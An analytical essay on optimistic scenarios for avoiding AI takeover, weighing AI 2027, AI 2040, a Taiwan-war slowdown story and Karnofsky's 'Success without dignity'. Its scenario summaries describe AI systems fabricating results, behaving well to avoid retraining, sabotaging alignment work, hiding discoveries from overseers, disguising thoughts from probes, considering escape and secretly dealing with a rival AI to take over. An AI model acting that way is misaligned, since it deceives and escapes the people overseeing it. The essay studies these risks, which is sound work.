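# The assumptions behind optimistic scenarios for avoiding AI takeover

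## What these scenarios are and what they have to assume

An optimistic AI scenario is an account of a future in which people build AI systems more capable than themselves and keep control of them. Researchers, forecasters and amateur writers have published such scenarios since the early 2020s. Some are a few paragraphs long, while others describe events year by year and include a dozen technical supplements. In April 2025 a member of LessWrong, an online forum where much of this discussion takes place, asked, "Are there any (semi-)detailed future scenarios where we win?" The member added that a description of utopia would not be enough, because the key question was "how did we actually get there?"

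Each step in a story where humanity keeps control depends on certain conditions. A story with a treaty assumes that governments were willing to sign it, and a story with a lucky experiment assumes that the luck occurred. Some of these conditions are quite likely to hold and others are not, and scenario writers do not always say which are which.

### The danger and its vocabulary

All these writers want to avoid AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes and people cannot reverse it. Mass unemployment is a separate problem, as is a small group of people using obedient AI to seize power, so a scenario can avoid takeover and still be bad to live in.

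Alignment means getting an AI system's goals and behaviour to match what the people responsible for it intend. A misaligned system pursues goals its developers did not intend. This can happen without malice, because developers train a modern AI system by rewarding some outputs and penalising others, rather than writing its goals line by line. The system ends up with whatever tendencies earned the rewards.

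*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that runs from 2025 to the arrival of superhuman AI, imagines a company training a system to report its research results honestly. At first the system sometimes invents data. Staff catch some of these cases and penalise them in training, and the rate of known fabrication falls. That rate would fall whether the system was becoming honest or getting better at fabricating data without being caught. In the scenario, the system passes its honesty tests on well-defined machine-learning tasks, where researchers can check the answers, but still tells them what they want to hear on questions they cannot check.

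A more capable system might behave well as a strategy. If it can recognise a test, and its developers would retrain it if they discovered its real goals, good behaviour protects those goals until the system no longer needs protection. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who led *AI 2027*, uses the term "hidden failures" for faults that become obvious only after it is too late to correct them. Engineers usually make a technology safe by using it, finding what breaks and repairing it, but hidden failures would defeat that method when it is most needed.

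Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms the best human experts in every field, and takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to superintelligence. Writers disagree about whether takeoff would last months or many years. Those who expect months point to automated AI research, in which AI systems invent and build better AI systems, so that each generation speeds up the next. In *AI 2027*, 300,000 copies of one system work at about 50 times human speed, but overall progress speeds up only about fiftyfold because the copies' experiments must share a limited supply of compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips in data centres) that trains and runs AI. How much that shortage would hold back real systems is one of the larger disagreements in the field.

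The last term is handoff, the point at which people entrust alignment work, or wider decisions, to AI systems they can no longer fully check. A government might choose it after years of study. A company might also gradually reach it without planning to, by letting its best model write the code, secure the network and design its own successor while the staff try to keep up.

### Why researchers write futures as stories

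*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, published by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by Kokotajlo, argues for writing scenarios mainly because the writer has to explain how each year leads to the next. A planner can write "the leading countries should cooperate on AI safety" without deciding who proposes the agreement or why anyone keeps to it. The project recommends asking at every step what happens next and whether each actor is already doing what best serves its own interests. Many proposals turn out to depend on somebody ignoring those interests for no stated reason. For instance, countries that sign an agreement to slow down would probably keep looking for ways out of it.

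The project found a gap of this kind in a draft of its second scenario, in which the United States and China agreed to pause before either had an AI system better than the best human programmers. Such a pact would be much harder to make robust without technology for checking compliance, much of which did not exist. The project therefore added a crash programme to develop it, set in an earlier year of the scenario. An essay could have left the gap unfilled. The essayist Gwern pointed out a similar gap in the slogan about beating China to advanced AI, which leaves out what the winner would do with its lead of perhaps a year.

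The method has drawbacks, most of which the AI Futures Project concedes. A story follows one path and can't gracefully say that "with 38% probability" a government nationalises its AI industry, so guesses and near-certainties look alike. Readers also can't easily tell which details matter most. Detail makes a scenario more persuasive than it should be, because people rate events they can easily picture as more likely, even though each added event makes the whole sequence less probable. A long scenario can also leave its largest assumptions unexamined. One reader of the AI Futures Project's finished scenario, *AI 2040*, observed that it assumes political leaders will have come to see AI policy as inseparable from rivalry with China by 2028. The same reader noted the lack of any version in which the US government simply takes over the AI companies.

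### Prediction, recommendation and assumption

A scenario contains three kinds of statement, and each needs a different test. A prediction is what the author thinks would happen in the circumstances, and events can confirm or refute it. A recommendation is what the author thinks people should do, and the test is whether doing it would help. An author can sensibly recommend something that few people are likely to do. An assumption is included because the story could not continue without it. It needs evidence from outside the story, because the coherence of the rest of the story does not support it.

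Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the first ending of *AI 2027*, which is a disaster, as a prediction. They had no particular ending in mind, repeatedly asked what would happen next, and scrapped and restarted the draft many times. They then added a more hopeful branch that starts from roughly the same premises, and titled an appendix "The slowdown ending is not a recommendation". The hopeful branch shows that a good ending is possible if certain things go right, which is a much weaker claim than many readers took from it. Kokotajlo and colleagues neither expected that ending nor advised aiming for it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, likens it in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026) to a hail mary, the desperate last throw of an American football game. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found "wildly optimistic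 miracles" in it.

*AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, belongs mainly to the second kind. The AI Futures Project calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction", and Rodriguez and Cox report that its authors give something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Kokotajlo told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that it is still good to recommend what would actually be good, even if the audience probably won't listen. But the scenario also contains the other two kinds. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of both scenarios, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America is wise in the story "by narrative fiat", while its rivals have to behave believably. American wisdom is therefore a large assumption, while China's consent to a deal is a conditional prediction that can be debated using what is known of Chinese interests.

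The researcher Richard Ngo, whose critique Mowshowitz discusses, calls *AI 2040* an "optimistic forecast" and complains that readers cannot tell what its authors want from what they included for realism. Many readers reported the same trouble. For example, people in the story hand important powers to AI systems around 2040, but Ngo and Mowshowitz would both prefer a slower handoff, and Mowshowitz says the authors would too. Alexander says the leap to superintelligence soon afterwards is there "just for narrative flow". Neither date is meant as advice, though even a careful reader could take it that way.

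Some scenario writers avoid the difficulty by leaving out recommendations. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), combines six major uncertainties into five contrasting futures. It includes no British policy response, so that officials can test their own policies against each future, and therefore does not show a route to safety.

### Two clocks

Underneath the variety, the problem has a simple form. One clock measures the time until AI systems could take control if they were misaligned. Call it C. The other measures the time until people know how to make such systems safe and have actually done so. Call it S. If the danger is real, humanity keeps control only when S is shorter than C. The overall chance of success is then

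P(success) = P(no danger) + P(danger) × P(S < C, given danger),

where "no danger" means that the systems would not take control even if people did nothing further to prevent it. Every optimistic assumption has to work on some part of this expression. It lengthens the first clock, shortens the second, or raises the chance that the danger is not as described.

Kokotajlo's estimates of how soon AI could become dangerous and how long alignment will take show why the scenarios need such assumptions. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, recorded in July 2026, his median estimate for full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. That would start the takeoff, and the danger would come later, but in the world of *AI 2040* superintelligence would follow by 2030 if governments did nothing. He thinks alignment will take more than a few months, and probably more than a year. With only human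 researchers, even a decade would probably be too short. He expects the work to be slow because hidden failures give researchers no quick feedback, and because developers may have to stop and retrain a system on a different design several times. Safety measures also take time and computing power. He allows that a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed might finish in a few years, but someone would first have to make them trustworthy.

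These are one forecaster's judgements, and the second clock is especially hard to read because nobody has solved the problem before. The first clock has visibly moved. Coding agents, AI systems that write software largely unaided, spread rapidly in early 2026, which Alexander credits *AI 2027* with predicting. That April, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in hacking ability. Mowshowitz remarks that the government's response to Mythos would have sounded fantastical a few months earlier, which is a reason to be cautious about calling any political assumption impossible.

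The clocks also affect each other. AI systems good enough to speed up alignment research can also speed up the building of stronger AI, so their help shortens both clocks, and the result depends on how developers divide the work. Competition also affects the first clock, which runs at the pace of the least careful developer near the front. A company with a two-month lead over the next developer can stop for two months to investigate a warning sign, but after that its caution no longer delays the arrival of dangerous systems.

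An earlier collection, *What success looks like* (Hobbhahn, Räuker, Mühlhäuser and colleagues, 2022), sketches six success stories that rely on a few basic moves. In one, an AI trading system crashes the stock market and governments clamp down on AI; in another, the United States and China agree to restrict its development. Both lengthen the first clock. In a third, a single state project has such a large head start that it can devote substantial resources to safety. Two others mostly assume away the danger: in one, alignment has a simple solution, and in the other, the first powerful system happens to do what its operators intend and then helps make later ones safe. In the remaining story, companies and regulators improve their tests, monitors and off switches faster than AI systems learn to evade them. They have to do this again with each new generation of systems, so a single comparison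 of S and C understates what the story requires. Hobbhahn and colleagues would have liked the easy-alignment story to be true but did not think it likely.

The later scenarios develop the same ideas in more detail. In Yitz's *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline* (2025), a trade war and its aftermath slow AI development by cutting the supply of chips. Karnofsky (2023), in *Success without dignity*, argues that the danger may be smaller than feared and that luck, with alignment help from roughly human-level AI, could be enough to avoid takeover. In the hopeful branch of *AI 2027*, one company gives up its most capable system and rebuilds from a weaker one that people can oversee. In *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments hold back superintelligence for a decade by agreement.

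## The view that outside events will slow AI down

AI development might slow down for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. A war could cut off the supply of chips, or investors could lose confidence. *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, which a LessWrong member called Yitz posted on 6 April 2025, is a story about such a slowdown. Yitz keeps most of the technical assumptions of *AI 2027*, along with its fictional companies (OpenBrain in America and DeepCent in China), but changes the politics. Yitz wrote it to show that superhuman AI by the end of the decade is not inevitable, but does not call this path the most likely one.

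### Depression, invasion and stall

The story opens in mid-2025 with an escalating trade war. OpenBrain's share price falls steeply, and to reassure investors the company releases its next model months early, although it is less aligned than the public has come to expect. A multibillion-dollar data centre purchase falls through, many smaller AI companies collapse, and by the end of the year people are talking about a second Great Depression. OpenBrain still quadruples its compute over the year, though it had hoped for more.

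By early 2026 America has lost most of its access to chips from Taiwan, the home of TSMC, the world's largest chipmaker. OpenBrain has so little competition left that it reuses old chips instead of ordering new ones. China, relying on older and smuggled chips, cannot keep up, and late that year it brings forward a long-planned invasion of Taiwan. America stays out, partly because it now gets so few chips from Taiwan. TSMC's engineers destroy their factory to keep it out of Chinese hands. America and China start building replacements, but these are more than four years away even in the most optimistic projections. The American president also caps the share of chips that OpenBrain may use for itself.

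In early 2027, AI is slightly better than people at most work done on a desktop computer, and DeepCent has a model, A1, that somewhat outperforms its best human researcher. In *AI 2027*, research would begin to accelerate explosively at this point. In this scenario, training A1 has already taken most of DeepCent's servers for over 90 days, so the company has little capacity to train a larger model. Copies of A1 also think so much alike that thousands of them contribute only as much as about ten extremely fast colleagues, speeding up research about threefold. By late 2027, new releases are mostly cosmetic and progress is very slow.

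The title calls this future "optimistic", though it includes a depression and the conquest of a democracy. Yitz concedes that the title is partly tongue-in-cheek and that this future is "in many ways quite horrific". It is optimistic only compared with the main ending of *AI 2027*, in which AI systems kill almost everyone. Even then, people in the story certainly suffer the war and the depression, and gain only a delay in a danger that may or may not be real. Nor could anyone responsibly adopt the story as a plan, because a government worried enough about AI takeover to welcome an invasion for its effect on chip supplies could restrict the chips directly, with far fewer deaths.

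### What the stall requires

For AI to stall in this way, several things have to be true together:

- AI progress depends on a continuing flow of new chips and new money.
- No substitute arrives in time, such as a factory elsewhere or a much more efficient way of training.
- The leading company does not race on with the chips it already has.
- Thousands of copies of a very capable model add up to only about ten researchers.

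How much AI progress depends on new chips is partly determined by how much more developers can get out of old ones. Roman Leventov, commenting on *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, expected AI agents to become very reliable within four years even if the underlying models got no better, because developers had barely begun to run a model several times on a problem, compare the answers and have a cheaper model check for omissions. These methods take computing power but don't require a larger training run.

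Funding for AI could run short even without a trade war. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, estimated that a single training system would cost around $100 billion by 2027. If agents were not reliable enough to automate AI research by then, Nesov expected spending to level off and progress to slow to the pace at which chips improve. So far, revenue growth has given investors reason to keep spending. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

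OpenBrain's restraint is harder to explain. It still owns the world's largest computing cluster, and Yitz accepts that it could train a model up to about ten times larger than its current ones. It holds back at first because it has no serious rival, and later because of the president's order. But by then China is openly describing the competition as a war and pooling all its resources to win. A president in that position might well give OpenBrain more chips rather than fewer.

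The assumption about copies probably matters most. A commenter called mishka thought it "very questionable" and an important crux. Yitz allows that researchers might still make AI about a hundred times more efficient before reaching theoretical limits. By late 2027 in the story, the cost of compute is halving in a year, and at that rate a hundredfold gain would take between six and seven years. If A1's copies did amount to thousands of researchers, they might find the same gain much sooner, without waiting for new factories.

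### Why surprises are to be expected

The general case for delay is stronger than this particular story, because the most advanced AI depends on few suppliers. In the compute forecast behind *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project names only TSMC as a maker of the wafers and packaging for AI chips and groups the rest as "others". It names three makers of the chips' memory. Buying from a different chip designer does not help much. According to *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026, Nvidia's next platform relies on 150 partners in Taiwan, its rival AMD also relies on Taiwanese companies, and OpenAI turned to TSMC to make its first in-house chip. President Trump expects half of chip manufacturing to be in the United States by 2029, but shortages of labour and water may hold the new factories back. Fan (2026), in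 *Taiwan’s global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*, reported that David Feith, a former technology director at the White House National Security Council, considers Taiwan's role irreplaceable for the foreseeable future.

Electricity is another constraint. A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter objected that *AI 2027* mentions power but does not model how hard it is to get. Other customers have already claimed most of the planned growth in the grid, so AI companies would have to outbid them and then win fights over permits.

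*AI 2027* has no shock of this size partly because of how its authors wrote it. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, described the problem in an interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). Suppose something drastic has a 3 percent chance of happening in any month. A writer who always picks the most likely next step will leave it out every time, even though the chance of at least one such event over three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about two in three. Lifland thinks the team probably should have included more such events, although critics would then have attacked whichever ones it chose.

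A scenario in which nothing slows AI down can be the most likely single scenario and still be improbable. In an example adapted from a comment on Max Harms's essay for MIRI, there is a 20 percent chance of no obstacle and a 10 percent chance of each of eight different obstacles. Having no obstacle is then twice as likely as any one obstacle, but there is an 80 percent chance that some obstacle arises. Harms adds that surprises do not cancel out, since a hardware breakthrough cannot speed AI up as much as strict regulation or the collapse of civilisation can slow it down. A scenario without surprises is therefore near the fast end of what could happen. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander similarly suggested reading the AI 2027 scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

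People who doubt that governments will ever agree to a pause have a further reason to look to outside causes. In the same discussion under Harms's essay, one commenter put the chance of a coordinated pause lasting decades at about 3 percent. Take that figure, and suppose, as Harms did for illustration, that AI able to do virtually all intellectual work arrives before 2050 with 80 percent probability if there is no pause and 30 percent if there is one. The chance of reaching 2050 without such AI is then

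0.97 × 0.20 + 0.03 × 0.70 ≈ 0.22,

and about nine tenths of it comes from futures with no pause. Those futures include ones where AI simply proves harder to build than expected, so wars and crashes account for only some of them.

Experience since April 2025 gives the argument modest support. In August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put real progress at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75 percent, a leading AI company would reach the point in mid-2027 where it would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI. Ordinary friction has delayed progress by months, and nothing on the scale of Yitz's depression or war has happened. The update's forecasts also now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone using its dates for planning has to add an allowance for wars and regulation.

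### How likely a war is, and what it would do

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay whose author claims no expertise on China, tries to quantify the largest of these risks. When the essay appeared, the prediction market Manifold put the chance of an invasion at about 22 percent by the end of 2027 and 37 percent before 2030. The author thought the first figure might be a little high. Estimates of the damage vary widely. One report expected other firms to catch up with TSMC in 20 months, while a more pessimistic analysis projected that world production of microprocessors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. Yitz's estimate of four years or more is well within that range.

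One of Harms's readers estimated that AI companies add about 10 percent to their computing power each month, and that even a complete halt in deliveries would therefore take many months to slow AI down considerably. Harms had not considered this and accepted the point.

Some of the politics in Yitz's version now looks doubtful. In it, China invades Taiwan partly because it is short of chips, but the Council on Foreign Relations article argues that Beijing wants Taiwan regardless of any economic benefit. That makes a war unconnected with AI quite possible. Washington's indifference is less believable, because American dependence on Taiwan has grown since 2025. If the United States joined the fighting, the war could be far larger than the swift one in the story.

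AI progress might also provoke the shock. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, suggests that Chinese leaders could look for ways to slow the United States down if they came to believe it was nearing a breakthrough. Such a disruption would come late, when AI systems were already close to being dangerous, and from a government that had just recognised how much was at stake. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that such a conflict would bring secret national projects and attacks on data centres, with little room for safety research, although enough mutual sabotage could also delay advanced AI considerably.

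### The missing years

Kokotajlo accepted that the loss of Taiwanese chip production could plausibly prevent superhuman AI in 2027. His main objection, in two comments on *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, was that the story ends too soon. He asked, "what about 2028 and 2029?" His organisation was offering $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario, according to AI Futures Project's *About Us*. He told Yitz that this was the best entry so far but did not meet the bar, mainly because it left out when the delayed AI would arrive and how that would end for humanity. The story stops just before the period he worries about most, since AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put his median date for the full automation of coding at mid-2028.

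The best reply is that a delay of even a few years could help a great deal. Yitz's new chip factories would not open until about 2031, and according to Harms in the MIRI essay, Kokotajlo has said that he is much less pessimistic about superintelligence built after 2030 than before. Harms agrees, and argues that researchers no longer need to rush ahead to see what the alignment problem looks like, because they can already do useful work on existing models. A stall would lengthen the time until AI could take control while safety research continued. Researchers would have several years to study systems of roughly human ability before much stronger ones replaced them.

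That reply assumes somebody uses the time to work on alignment, but Yitz describes no progress in alignment. The only change in safety comes early, when a shortage of money pushes OpenBrain to release a worse-aligned model. After the invasion, both governments spend heavily on factories that will restart the race.

A chip shortage could also remove the lead that allows a careful developer to stop and investigate a problem. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* tests this with a simple simulation. OpenBrain starts in May 2025 with about nine times DeepCent's compute, and an invasion then cuts its supply of new chips to an eighteenth. In one version, research progress grows with the square root of compute. If China invades in March 2026 and later steals OpenBrain's best model, the American lead shrinks to three months; if it invades that November, the lead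 is eight months. In another version, progress is directly proportional to compute, as it might be once AI systems do the research. The March invasion then leaves the two countries level, which makes the hopeful branch of *AI 2027* impossible because it depends on having a few months to spare.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that China's compute would keep growing about fivefold a year after the invasion. But China also gets many of its chips from Taiwan, as *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* points out, and the United States would almost certainly stop selling it more in a war. America might therefore keep much of its advantage. However, the Council on Foreign Relations article reports that Chinese regulators are considering banning companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from using foreign chip factories. If China learns to manage without Taiwan's chips,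 a later war would hurt the American position more than an early one.

In Yitz's scenario, the stall gives safety campaigners time to seek a treaty but is not itself a solution. At the end of 2027, they are trying to persuade two world leaders to limit new chip factories until researchers have solved alignment. Yitz calls this "an uphill battle" but points to nuclear weapons as a precedent. The campaigners have until the factories already under construction open. If there is no treaty by then, the race will resume, and each new chip will do more than before because researchers will have made AI more efficient in the meantime.

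## The view that luck and helpful AI systems can be enough

Holden Karnofsky's 2023 essay *Success without dignity* was the first full statement of the view that luck might be enough. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had already written two success stories in which a leading AI company and a standards organisation made many good choices. In this essay, he asked how humanity would do without those choices. His scenario involved no war, crash or treaty, and he assumed that the research fields concerned with AI takeover would stop growing and have no surprising insights. He still put the chance of avoiding takeover at more than 10 percent.

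Karnofsky thinks such a modest claim should be the default, because takeover is a fairly specific event and anyone who calls it almost certain needs a strong argument. He was disagreeing with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. "Dignity" means handling the problem competently, and Karnofsky expects little of it. He predicts unreliable alignment methods, standards that companies can game, and reckless people inside even the best companies. But he argues that most successful human efforts, including the eradication of smallpox, look messy up close, so a badly flawed effort could still prevent takeover.

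### Making the first systems safe

The first stage is to build AI systems of roughly human ability that are safe enough to use. Karnofsky has in mind systems trained first to predict large amounts of text and then through reinforcement learning, in which people reward some behaviour and discourage the rest. He thinks this would probably, but not certainly, produce dangerous systems, and that the result depends on four things.

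The first is how accurate the feedback is. Feedback is accurate when a system can't score better by deceiving or manipulating the people who grade it. Companies might invest heavily in accuracy even if they weren't worried about takeover. For example, they could split a task into parts that people can check, or have AI systems debate and supervise each other.

Even with accurate feedback, a system could learn different rules. "Do what the supervisor is hoping for" and "do whatever gets the reward" lead to the same behaviour as long as the supervisor catches every trick. Karnofsky's second question is therefore whether the system would naturally learn the intended rule. A system trained on a large amount of human writing may already have a good concept of what a supervisor hopes for. It would also have the concept of fooling the supervisor, but a system with only human-level ability might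 find that hard to get away with under basic audits. Training could then favour the intended rule.

The third question is whether training rewards steps or outcomes. A system that takes hundreds of unsupervised steps and then earns a reward if people like the result has many opportunities to learn that cheating works. If people instead approve each step, the system could still learn to do what they mistakenly want, but it would have much less reason to pursue a result by any available means.

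The last question is whether capable AI tends to form ambitious goals, which would give it a reason to seek power. Karnofsky considered this unsettled and noted that modern training methods are not clearly designed to produce systems with such goals.

In 2023 the shortest path to very capable AI looked fairly good on these points, because the best models had learned mostly from text, with very little reinforcement learning. Karnofsky guessed that companies would rely more on outcome-based training, and they have since done so.

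He also listed precautions that might work without any new breakthrough. Companies could train watchdog systems to argue that other systems are dangerous, and reward only the arguments that hold up when people investigate a random sample in depth. They could search for situations in which a system misbehaves and train it on those. They might even train a system on its own internal states, penalising signs of dishonesty, though that could teach it to disguise those states. Karnofsky hopes a system of roughly human ability wouldn't be good enough at disguising them. Several of his arguments similarly rest on the idea that early systems may be too weak to get around a precaution, even if a way around it exists. These arguments weaken as systems improve, so the first stage can provide only a limited period of safety.

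### Using their numbers

In the second stage, people use that period to deal with two remaining threats. Someone may build more advanced systems that escape the early precautions, and cheaper technology may let careless or malicious people build dangerous systems. To counter these threats, people now have a huge supply of AI labour to study alignment, test for danger and enforce standards.

Karnofsky describes three ways this could end well:

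- The AI researchers find a cheap alignment method that keeps working as systems become more capable, and most developers adopt it.
- They produce a decisive demonstration of danger, and governments respond with strict standards and monitoring.
- Something else changes the situation, such as AI becoming so good at repairing security holes that people can contain even very capable systems.

Any of these could make misaligned systems rare compared with aligned ones. The aligned majority could then help to keep them rare.

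The same labour could also build stronger AI faster. Karnofsky accepts this, but points out that alignment research might not need to keep pace for long, because one decisive success might be enough. His follow-up, *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, adds that a company several months ahead of the rest could do huge amounts of automated alignment research before anyone caught up. He also imagines a persuasive demonstration in which a system misbehaves and then seems extremely well-behaved after training, but researchers examine its internal workings and find that it is checking each situation for a chance to misbehave secretly.

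How much could AI systems do in a few months? In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he speaks of "millions of person-years" of work. The numbers in *AI 2027* are of that size. Its 300,000 copies, thinking at 50 times human speed for three months, put in

300,000 × 50 × 0.25 = 3.75 million person-years.

But progress in the story speeds up only fiftyfold, so those three months equal about twelve years of ordinary research. Kokotajlo thinks a decade of purely human alignment work is probably too short, and twelve years is only a little longer. The problems best suited to automation need a lot of thought and few large experiments. Karnofsky singles out interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as do Kokotajlo and colleagues.

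### Three objections and a harder one

Karnofsky answers three objections to this picture. One is that AI could become far more capable than its supervisors so quickly that nobody has safe, roughly human-level systems to help with the harder problem. He sees no reason to put the probability of this above 50 percent, and thinks even a few months with such systems might be enough. Much depends on whether automated AI research mainly produces more systems or smarter ones. A growing population of human-level systems would be easier to manage, but he admits in a footnote that smarter systems seem more likely to him.

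Another objection is that AI might not reach human ability without acquiring ambitious, misaligned goals. Karnofsky had argued about this at length with Nate Soares of MIRI and did not accept it as the default. The remaining objection is that attack may be so much easier than defence that a few misaligned systems could cause a catastrophe even when aligned ones greatly outnumber them. He replies that capable people who want to cause mass destruction occasionally appear, and none has yet caused it alone.

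He gives each objection less than a 50 percent chance of being right, but together they could still make failure likely. If the three objections are independent, each has a 40 percent chance of being right, and any one of them would be fatal, then the chance that all three are wrong is 0.6³, or about 22 percent. That fits his claim of "more than 10 percent".

By the time of the 80,000 Hours interview, he had become more hopeful, although he rated humanity's handling of AI close to 0 out of 10. He put the odds of things going well at roughly 50/50 even if people remained reckless. By then he had joined Anthropic, which his wife co-founded and in which he has a large financial stake. He now thinks the first stage requires less than full alignment, because early systems could be misaligned in various ways and still do useful work, provided they are not all seeking power. If several companies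 took precautions, their systems could help detect and stop rogue ones.

He also describes a strategy that poses a much harder problem for this view. A misaligned system could be helpful and honest while people gave it more and more responsibility, and wait until it was writing everyone's code and running much of the economy. Alignment researchers might find some worrying internal signals but would have no bad behaviour to point to. People would then enter the second stage believing that the first had succeeded, and would hand the alignment research to the systems they needed to guard against.

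### The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*

The hopeful branch of *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, starts from a situation like that one. Agent-4, OpenBrain's best system, does badly on all four of Karnofsky's conditions. Its training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks and enforces honesty only where answers are easy to check. Agent-4 learns to value success and to treat OpenBrain's written rules as an annoyance. As a group, its many copies also tend to protect themselves and gain influence. By September 2027, Agent-4 is planning to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain.

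First, someone has to discover the plan. In the story, Agent-4's predecessor, Agent-3, which tests it, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their results on some alignment tasks, as though the undisturbed copies had been sabotaging the work. Probes that monitor Agent-4's internal activity also flag thoughts about deception and takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. Neither finding is conclusive, and such probes raise many false alarms. This ending depends on Agent-4 making mistakes that a slightly more careful system would have avoided, and Kokotajlo and colleagues say in a footnote that they find it "very plausible" that nobody would catch the scheming at all.

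OpenBrain's alignment researchers set out the evidence in an internal memo. A whistleblower leaks it to the *New York Times*, and public anger pushes the government into joint oversight of the company. A committee of executives and officials hears the case for stopping Agent-4, with China's DeepCent only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to slow down. In the disastrous ending it votes 6–4 to carry on, so the outcome depends on two people changing their votes. Max Harms, in the MIRI essay, doubts that political leaders would take the danger so seriously. In his experience, how much people worry about misalignment depends mostly on their prior beliefs. Leaders used to managing humans would probably ask for better oversight of the system they have, rather than a different kind of system. He does not hold this point firmly.

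After the vote, OpenBrain has to keep control of Agent-4 while it investigates. It cuts off the memory that Agent-4's copies share, so they must write to each other in English, and brings in several dozen outside experts to join the project's ten or so alignment researchers. The team isolates frozen copies from different weeks and asks each the same questions about its research. The copies can't coordinate their answers, so they contradict each other. The investigators learn that Agent-4 had largely worked out how to read a model's thoughts from its internal workings and had hidden the discovery. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

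Agent-4 doesn't escape during this time, even though it had been running the company's cybersecurity. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that it would judge an escape too likely to attract attention. Harms thinks a system in its position would have read *AI 2027*, foreseen a shutdown and escaped as a precaution.

OpenBrain then returns to a more transparent design. The new model, Safer-1, reasons in English, and the company avoids training that reasoning to look good. Safer-1 speeds up research by a factor of only 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4, and it is still misaligned. But people can read its reasoning, so they would soon notice any serious plotting. According to another footnote, OpenBrain uses Agent-4's help to train Safer-1, because people alone could no longer keep up with the research. The plan therefore depends on Agent-4, which is already suspected of sabotage, working honestly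 on its own replacement.

From there, each model helps to build the next. Hundreds of researchers try different training methods on Safer-1, read the resulting models' thoughts, and compare those thoughts with the behaviour they wanted. They use debates between AI systems, make it harder for a model to tell when it is in training, and may raise the share of computing power spent on alignment training from about 1 percent to 40 percent. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is both aligned and transparent. Safer-3 is too complex for people to follow, but Safer-2 can. In April they have Safer-4, which is superintelligent. AI systems have written most of the tests and most of the argument that it is safe. Some staff beg for more time but don't get it, because DeepCent is close behind.

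The researchers have barely six months between the vote and superintelligence, and their method has a flaw that more effort would not fix. They train many models and reject those whose thoughts look bad. Some of the remaining models may be aligned, but others may just have thoughts that look harmless. Harms calls this an instance of "The Most Forbidden Technique", because selecting for apparent safety gradually spoils the evidence that developers rely on. Karnofsky saw the same problem in training a system on its internal states, and by 2028 in the story the systems are capable enough to disguise their thoughts. A mistake at Safer-2 could also pass undetected to every later model.

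### Compute and the bargain with China

By December 2027, the slowdown has used up OpenBrain's two-month lead over DeepCent. OpenBrain stays competitive only because the President has used emergency powers to close the advanced AI projects of the next five American companies and sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. Its share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 to 50 percent, five times DeepCent's. AI systems now do all the research in both countries, so human talent can no longer make up for a shortage of chips, and OpenBrain slowly regains its lead. For this to work, the heads of the other companies have to accept token payments and seats in the new organisation instead of going to court.

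Harms thinks the initial lead is unrealistic. He expects several American companies to be within a few months of each other, and thinks a country that went back to a weaker model would lose the race. If both countries paused, he expects people who oppose the pause to take the models elsewhere and start again.

The bargain with China comes last, and AI systems negotiate its real terms. In December the two governments consider a pause, a joint project and an international inspectorate, and agree on none of them. In February the President rejects a compromise and decides to try to win outright. Both countries start building robot armies. Meanwhile DeepCent, which could not risk slowing down, has settled for an alignment method that only seemed likely to work, and its new model is misaligned. In July 2028 that model secretly offers Safer-4 a deal. Safer-4 will get most of the resources in space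 for the Americans, DeepCent's model will get the rest, and the two will design a third system to enforce the agreement. China's leaders hear only about an attractive peace treaty. Two years later they lose power in a bloodless coup that the AI systems planned.

The peace thus depends on neither side attacking during the arms race, on the American system being aligned, and on the Chinese one settling for a share. For China, the outcome is an AI takeover. Even for the Americans it is only a partial success, since a misaligned system keeps some of the resources in space.

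Kokotajlo and colleagues write that they disagree with many of the choices people make in this branch, and that it takes a hopeful view of how hard alignment is technically. They call it their best guess at how people could muddle through, starting from the trouble the story has reached by late 2027. They add that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something like this ending.

### A good default or a late decision

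Karnofsky relies on the first capable systems turning out reasonably well-behaved by default, in which case companies can be careless about many things and still get useful help from them. The slowdown ending begins after the systems have turned out badly. Its outcome depends on ten people who happen to have a lead and must decide within weeks whether to use it up by slowing down.

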